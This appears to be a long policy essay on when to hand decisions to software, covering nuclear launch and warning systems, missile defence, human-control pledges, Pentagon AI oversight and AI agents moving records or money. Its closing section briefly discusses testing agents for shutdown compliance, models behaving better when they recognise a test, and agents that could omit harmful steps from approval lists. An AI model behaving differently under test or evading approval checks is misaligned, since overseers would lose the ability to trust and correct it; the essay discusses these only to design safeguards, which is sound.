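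The two officers in a missile crew must both act for a launch to go ahead. At the Delta One control centre, according to the National Park Service, their launch switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both keys alone. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that the Air Force also screens its crews, removing people who might launch without orders and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

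The rule gives some support for screening out hesitant officers, though doing so sounds alarming. An underground crew has a valid code but can't see the sensor data, so its doubts would stop good orders about as often as bad ones. Doubt is much more useful higher up, where people can see the evidence.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it paid off the whole $894 million loan instead. The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve such a payment. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, quoting the court, explains that an employee had to fill in three fields on the screen to hold back the principal. All three people believed that one field was enough, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection.

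Suppose half of each crew's wrongful launches in the table above came from a cause all the crews share, such as a mistaken order with valid codes. Requiring two crews to agree would then reduce wrongful launches from 1% to about 0.5%, not to 0.01%, and requiring ten would still leave the figure at 0.5%.

Citibank caught a larger mistake in April 2024 because somebody looked at different evidence. It had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both looked at the transaction itself and missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem in the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

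Redundant sensors can also fail together. In a 1987 analysis included in notes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Carter thought such sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing. Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can backfire: one fault may affect all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of those three ideas.

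Political tension can also become a shared error. Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, one faulty sensor would have been enough for high confidence, because the tension counted as the second sign. Suppose a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely. In the worked example, the chance that a raw alarm is real rises from about 0.01% to about 1%. If the alarm also passes the machine's check, the chance is about 91%. If officers count the tension in place of that check, they report high confidence even though the chance is still about 1%.

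The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tension soared within months of the November 1979 alarm, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. People assessing the same test data then might have been much less sceptical of it.

### A test for delegation

Before handing a decision to software, a government or company can ask five questions that the rule depends on. The first is whether anyone can undo the act, because N is small if they can. The second is how much harm a delay would do, which is A. The third is how often real cases occur. When they are rare, most alarms are false and developers have little data to train or test the software on. The fourth is whether there is independent evidence to check the output against, because without it a human approver can't tell which outputs to reject. The fifth is whether somebody can see an error in time to limit the damage.

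In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security asks nearly the same question about military AI: if the system fails, "how bad can it go before there's time for a human" to step in?

| | Launch order | Sorting warning data | Missile defence | AI agent deleting records or moving money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Yes, if the raw data stay available | No | Often, with backups or a holding period |
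| Cost of delay | Silo missiles, perhaps command links | Part of the president's time | Possibly the ship or the city | Usually small |
| Real cases | None so far | Many harmless detections, no attacks | None or many, depending on the war | Constant |
| Independent evidence | Sometimes, within minutes | Yes, from other sensors | Often none in the seconds available | Yes, such as balances or the original request |
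| Errors visible in time? | No | False alarms yes, discarded attacks no | Rarely | Usually, if somebody looks |
| Sensible division | A person decides, and software may raise objections | Software sorts and discards nothing | Software fires within narrow limits | Software acts alone up to a limit |

### Launch orders

The decision to launch nuclear weapons fails the test for delegation on almost every count. McGuire argues that having the president make the first decision to use them has little downside, apart from a few very stressful minutes, while removing people would add a great deal of risk for little benefit. For a country whose submarines would survive an attack, the rule leads to the same conclusion. He thinks Russia's position is different, because its leaders trust their subordinates less and have more to fear from a strike on the leadership.

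Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk discussion, raised a harder objection when he asked why we should keep a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" when AI will soon do much of this intelligence work better. Suppose a better machine passed only one false alarm in 10,000. In the worked example, an alarm that passed the machine would have about a 51% chance of being real, and one that the selective person also passed would have about a 90% chance. The person is far less accurate than the machine but still nearly doubles the chance, because the two make different mistakes. So an AI's better performance is not enough reason to remove people, unless their errors turn out to be the same as the AI's or they stop real warnings about as often as false ones.

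Software could also add hesitation here, for example by showing the president that no radar has confirmed the satellite's report. But it should not be able to block an order, because an enemy who learned to trigger the block could prevent the country from launching its weapons.

McGuire draws the line at the first use of nuclear weapons and expects that AI would make many of the decisions after it. That line is hard to justify, because later strikes are just as irreversible, and one that spreads the war to cities could make N larger than before. The better argument for delegation after first use is that A has grown too, because communications are failing and a leader who waits may lose the ability to respond.

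### Sorting warning data

A warning system has to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, a balance that Hart and Goldwater called "a continuing problem". Software is well suited to sorting these detections because routine ones are plentiful, the work is fast and repetitive, and people can reverse a bad classification if they still have the original data.

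Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist who argued for AI in the debate with Scharre, would use it for nearly everything short of authorising a launch. She said that missile warning already relies on AI to process signals, and that sorting data and calculating flight paths faster would give people more time to think. Scharre answered that an algorithm's prediction could add confusion if leaders didn't know whether to trust it, and that a system might work well in peacetime but fail in a war unlike anything in its training data.

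His objection is strong against software that announces an attack or recommends a response. It is weaker against software that ranks fifty detections for an officer, because the officer still looks at them. If the software passes on a false alarm, officers can catch the mistake later, but if it discards the first sign of a real attack, nobody sees that anything is missing. The sensible limit is to let the software rank, match and explain detections but never delete one. Officers should also keep a direct view of the sensors on a separate screen, as Omaha had in June 1980.

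### Missile defence and other cases where hesitation kills

Missile defence is the strongest military case for automation. A ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a captain who uses that time to ask questions may lose the crew. The right threshold for firing depends on what else the target could be.

Assuming that firing would have saved all 37 sailors who died on the USS Stark, the threshold for firing depends on who a mistaken shot would kill. If it would kill the two crew members of a military jet, as the Patriot battery's did in 2003, then counting lives alone, the crew should fire when the probability of an attack exceeds 2/(37 + 2), or about 5%. If it would kill the 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655, the threshold is 290/(37 + 290), or about 89%. The same crew should therefore fire at once on a weak sign of an attack when nothing else is in the air, but wait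 for near certainty beside a civilian air route.

Software can apply the low threshold to tracks that no aircraft could fly, such as the steep, fast descent of a ballistic missile. When there is time, a person should decide whether to fire on anything that might have people in it. That boundary is hard to draw, as the Tornado case shows, because the computer had classified the plane as a missile. A battery's commanders also need to narrow the automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are flying, as they were over Iraq.

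A human approver with only a few seconds and no second source of information adds delay without adding much selectivity. Scharre made this point about cars, saying that a driver who has been sitting idle at 70 miles an hour cannot realistically spot a failure and take over in a split second. Schneider said he would choose a Waymo driverless car over an ordinary human driver every time. Scharre accepted that self-driving cars may already be safer than people, who drive badly enough that some 30,000 Americans die on the roads each year. He also supports autopilots on planes, because taking off and landing are repeatable tasks that engineers can test in peacetime.

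Driving is easier to delegate than nuclear launch, partly because developers could learn from millions of ordinary journeys on the same roads the cars would later use, and from accidents along the way. Scharre doubts that good driverless cars could have been developed without those accidents, and nuclear command has no room for accidents of that kind. A car can also usually slow down and stop when its software can't interpret a situation. The equivalent for a nuclear force is to do nothing, and automatic launch removes that option.

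### An agent with access to records and money

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as tidying a database or paying invoices. Most of its actions are frequent, can be checked and do little harm if delayed, so requiring approval for every step would waste people's time and teach them to click "yes" out of habit. A few are closer to a nuclear launch. Deleting the only copy of a medical archive is permanent, and money sent to the wrong people may be very hard to get back.

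Citibank's mistaken payment on the Revlon loan falls in between. Some creditors returned the money, but ten asset managers did not. An appeals court ruled in September 2022, two years after the payment, that the bank could recover about $500 million from them, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). By then Revlon was bankrupt. The payment was technically reversible, but the bank would have done far better to wait an hour before sending it.

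A company can use the rule to decide when to involve a person. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and a careful human check costs $5. If lost money can't be recovered and the checker always catches the error, checking is worthwhile for payments above $5,000. If the checker catches only half the errors, that threshold rises to $10,000. If the checker catches all of them but the bank can recover nine-tenths of any wrong payment, it rises to $50,000. Making an act easier to undo therefore lets a company delegate more of it.

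Companies can often leave time to catch an AI agent's mistake before it becomes irreversible. An agent's "delete" command can keep records recoverable for 30 days, and a large payment to a new recipient can wait overnight. The person who approves the payment should see the original invoice and the account balance as well as the agent's summary. Someone who reads only the summary, like the unselective person in the worked example, has little basis for telling a mistaken payment from a correct one.

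An AI agent that makes payments needs a separate cap on the total it can move in an hour, because it can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Someone at Citibank noticed the $81 trillion error after 90 minutes, when there was one wrong entry to reverse. In that time, an agent making 100 payments a minute on a similar mistake would have sent 9,000, each small enough to pass without approval. The hourly cap would stop it even if no single payment looked wrong.

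## What would keep a human decision real?

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all promised in some form that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Some of these promises leave much more room for AI than others. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes most of the wording below.

| Commitment | Key words | Legal force |
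|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Executive policy, which a later president can replace |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Working paper for a non-proliferation conference |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's own summary of a meeting |
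| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Law, but a statement of policy with no penalty |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over command systems, including any AI in them | Recommendation to governments |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National report to a non-proliferation conference |
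| United States, 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the same conference |

None of these texts provides for inspections. In 2023 American officials also put the "informing and executing" promise into a draft declaration on military AI for other governments to join, but the published version omits it. Kimball thinks national policies are inadequate because leaders can change them, and wants new laws and international agreements.

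### What the promises leave open

The statement by Biden and Xi covers the least, because it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a strike after reading an AI's assessment of the warning data would satisfy it. Perimeter arguably would too, because a few duty officers in a bunker still have to order the launch.

The American, British and French wording also covers the actions that inform a decision. A warning crew's assessment informs the president, so on a natural reading a person has to take part in it. But the promise doesn't specify what that person has to see or understand. An officer who reads out a confidence level calculated by software is in the loop, as were the officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship. Each government can also decide which actions are "critical", and that might not include a program's discarding of faint detections before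 anyone sees them.

The phrase about human action in section 1638 covers only carrying out the president's decision. A false warning does its harm earlier, by influencing what the president decides. Russia's report mentions strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, but Perimeter is meant for use when those leaders are dead. Russian officials could reply that the leaders exercise their oversight when they switch Perimeter on.

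These gaps already matter. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Within months, the United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop when informing the president. Both statements can be true, because a person can read the AI's interpretation. Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Inter Press Service that governments broadly agree on human control in nuclear decisions but not on how to define it or put it into practice.

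### The votes at the United Nations

Governments without nuclear weapons have tried to make the promise more specific. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers the whole command system, not only the final decision. It urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other governments how they apply this, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

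The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

The United States opposed the resolution even though the resolution cites the American statement with China. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general by saying it feared a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024. If the same reasoning lay behind both votes, Washington objects more to outside supervision than to human control itself. Either way, other governments have to take the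 promise on trust.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement weakened by opposition from the United States, Russia and others. It left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

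### Why nobody can easily check

Governments can count missile launchers from a distance, which is why Kimball thinks they could verify a freeze on launcher numbers. But a satellite can't show whether an officer at a console is weighing the evidence or repeating a program's answer, and an inspector inside the building might not be able to tell either. Governments would be reluctant to show inspectors the code, since it could reveal how to fool the system, and engineers could install a different version after the inspectors left. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, conclude that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. They also point out that some nuclear-armed states had not explicitly made such a promise.

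A government may be unable to check whether it is keeping its own promise. Shanahan worried that officers and presidents might not know when AI had shaped what they were reading. If they don't know, they can't tell another government whether it had.

Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts how they use AI in their command systems. The group could not verify these reports, since it would learn only what governments chose to tell it. Reporting might still push governments to define terms such as "critical" and "control", which they have so far avoided defining.

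Saltini and Pan would set a limit on the risk instead. Governments could agree, for example, to keep the chance of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year, whatever mix of people and software they used. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators set a goal of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and later rules gave operators more freedom in how to meet such goals.

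To estimate the risk, analysts would trace each way an error could lead to a launch, counting human review as a safeguard only to the extent that the reviewers would catch errors. Suppose a warning program falsely reports an attack once in ten years. Backup systems fail to correct one such error in 100, officers who check the source data miss one in ten of those that remain, and leaders launch in response to one in 100 of the false warnings that reach them. The chance of an accidental launch from this cause is then one in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers trust the program so much that they miss nine errors in ten, the chance rises to nine in a million.

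The objection is that nobody knows the real risk. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9% a year is 90,000 times the limit of one in ten million, and their results ranged very widely. No government could use a method that imprecise to prove that its risk was below the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, but argue that even a failed attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. The method is more useful for comparing two designs of the same system, because many of the unknowns are the same for both.

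### More time

Without time to check, a person who refuses is only guessing. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at a forum held before the ban treaty conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. As a remedy, Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

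In Barrett and colleagues' model, five extra minutes would be enough to identify about three-quarters of the false alarms still unexplained at the start of that time.

The main objection to taking extra minutes to check a warning is that a country may lose vulnerable missiles or command posts in that time. This risk is more serious for Russia than for a country with submarines safely at sea. For the United States, the harder problem may be keeping the extra time for checking. A commander could order warning crews to use all the time AI saves to check the warning again, but could also cancel that order in a crisis.

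### Evidence from outside the AI

An officer also needs something to compare the AI's answer with. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, recommended that any intelligence or surveillance system that uses AI include several independent ways of checking the facts. One of her reasons was that an opponent can fool image-recognition software with altered images.

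AI could supply some of the checks itself. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Looking for odd readings might have helped with false alarms that began in a sensor, but it would not have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, which was downstream of the sensors, unless the software also monitored what NORAD was sending out.

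But the checks could lose their independence if one program handles all the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine information from satellites, radars and other intelligence, and to find connections analysts might miss. If the same model interprets the satellite picture and the radar track, one error could affect both, and an officer would mistake them for two independent confirmations. At least one feed should reach the officers without passing through the model.

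A strict rule requiring a second source would create a different weakness. In a real attack, submarine-launched missiles might destroy the radars first, and a president who had to wait for radar confirmation might never get it. The rule would work better if losing a radar triggered a separate check on what had happened to it, like the one a bomber made over Thule in 1961. The loss should not automatically count as evidence of an attack or of a false alarm.

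### Separating the warning from the advice

Kimball wants what he calls firebreaks, barriers that stop a command system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps detect an attack would have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons. He would also bar AI from choosing targets in nuclear war plans or revising them during a war.

A physical break between the warning and launch systems would stop a software error from firing a missile directly, but a person could still act on the error. If the warning program falsely reported an attack with great confidence, the president might order a launch through a separate system that worked perfectly.

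The ban on AI targeting addresses more of that problem. Weiner's survey experiment showed that the list of options affects the choice, so a program that drew up the list could influence a president without recommending anything. Keeping warning and targeting separate would also let the warning crew report its confidence before anyone considered the strike options.

Military planners reasonably object that prepared plans go out of date during a war, so a president with a few minutes to decide might aim missiles at silos that are already empty. Software could update the list of occupied silos and leave the choice of targets to people, although whoever controls that list also has some influence over the targets.

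### Authority to stop

Kania proposed something like a circuit breaker, which would stop an automated operation if it exceeded preset limits. She meant it for fields such as cyber operations, where people may be too slow to control each step. In a nuclear warning centre, people usually have at least a few minutes, so officers could have the authority to stop the process themselves.

Giving many people the authority to block an order would weaken the "always" side of the tradeoff. If ten officers had that authority, and each independently blocked 2% of genuine orders by mistake, about 18% of genuine orders would fail. An enemy could also stop a genuine order by deceiving or bribing just one officer.

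A right to pause would be less disruptive than a right to veto. An officer who doubted a warning could hold it for one minute and state the reason, after which it would go up the chain with the doubt attached. General Kehler said he would have responded to an irregular order in much the same way. The officers would have to share a single pause, because ten separate pauses could use up most of the time a president has to decide.

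### Practice, and what happens after a mistake

Operators rarely see a system fail dangerously, so they need to practise handling such failures. Kania called for new forms of training, and perhaps specialised careers, for people who work with these systems. They would learn where the algorithms tend to go wrong and how to trust them enough to use them while still checking their output.

Research on automation bias gives little support to short training courses. Long practice at judging evidence without the machine looks more promising, since the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting its wrong suggestions.

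Realistic drills can also cause false alarms. Airport security staff practise on images of fake weapons that software adds to scans of real bags. A warning centre could not safely do the same, because a simulated attack on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979. It would have to train its crews on a separate system, so they would know they were training.

Officers also learn from what happens to their colleagues. The navy removed the captain of the USS Stark, which had not fired at its attacker, but the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his time in command. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork. An ambitious officer could reasonably conclude that waiting is riskier for a career than acting.

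American pilots who promptly report their own unintended errors to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A warning centre could similarly protect an officer who paused, gave a reason and turned out to be wrong.

Commanders may object that this would reward indecision, which the Air Force tries to screen out of its launch crews. But the protection could apply only to the officers who assess the warning data, which launch crews can't see. An officer who paused at every alarm would still be unsuited to the job, and a record of pauses and the reasons for them would help superiors identify such officers.

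### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could look for missing safeguards without waiting for an agreement with their rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, urges every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These periodic, independent reviews examine how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

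Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved mostly as its designers intended, that engineers could test it adequately, and that human judgement was central to decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. A review would therefore have to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as the launch chain.

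The proposal avoids the verification problem, because a government can examine its own systems without showing them to an enemy. It would also help officials find out where AI already affects what they read. But other countries would have little reason to trust a secret review, and its findings could soon be out of date. If a government reviewed its systems every five years and its suppliers updated a model every three months, the model would change about twenty times between reviews, so major updates would need their own checks.

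Reviewers may also be hard to find. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

### Who checks at the Pentagon?

In October 2026 Congress's auditors, the GAO, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the Pentagon oversees its AI. According to the report, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. Until August 2025 the office responsible for AI policy reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. The Pentagon then moved it down a level, under the head of research and engineering.

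The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for the team that works on "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, but only three were filled in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That is one person for every 126 uses of AI, although the military services and agencies do most of the detailed work themselves.

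The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that the council still had no charter and that 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The Marine Corps told the auditors that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, which would hold nuclear warning data. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models did not come with enough information about their data or algorithms.

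The auditors also asked ten services and agencies about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents in four cases said no requirement matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure anyone would continuously monitor the output. The auditors warned against generalising from ten cases. The survey did not include Strategic Command, so the results provide little direct evidence about nuclear command.

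Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, defended the reorganisation in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it gave the office an opportunity "to move much more quickly". He may be right about delivery, but faster delivery means more work for the three people doing the checks. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Its officials had also told the auditors that the office was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the restructuring.

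The difficulty is partly that the programme has two aims. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy presented responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. Well-tested software deserves more trust, but an office that has to encourage people to use AI may find it awkward to tell them when to stop.

### Agents that must fail first

Companies can apply a similar rule to AI agents. Under Microsoft's draft code of September 2026, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than break a rule.

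The code would settle in advance which mistake an agent should prefer. If an invoice lacks a required approval, the agent should leave it unpaid, which usually does little harm. Stopping halfway through a job can do more damage. If an agent moving medical records deletes each original before checking the copy, a shutdown at the wrong moment could lose a record for good. Developers therefore have to arrange the steps so that the agent can stop safely at any point, in this case by having it check every copy before it deletes anything.

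The rule also depends on the agent recognising that a step would break it. Developers could test this by giving an agent tasks it can complete only by breaking a rule and counting how often it stops. They could also shut it down in the middle of ordinary tasks and see whether it tries to continue. The tests would need to resemble real work, since a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than usual.

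An agent could also ask a person before every doubtful step, but people soon approve such requests out of habit. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 10,000 would do serious harm. That makes 50,000 requests a year, five of them harmful. An attentive person who catches nine in ten harmful requests would stop four or five a year. Someone who approves out of habit and catches one in ten would probably stop one every two years.

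If the company required approval only for the 2% of steps that nobody could undo, the person would see four requests a day, or 1,000 a year. If all five harmful requests were among them, one in 200 would be harmful, and the person would have several minutes for each request. If the company's list of irreversible steps missed one of the five, an attentive person would still stop three or four a year. People should draw up the list, because an agent that chose which of its steps needed approval could leave out a harmful one.
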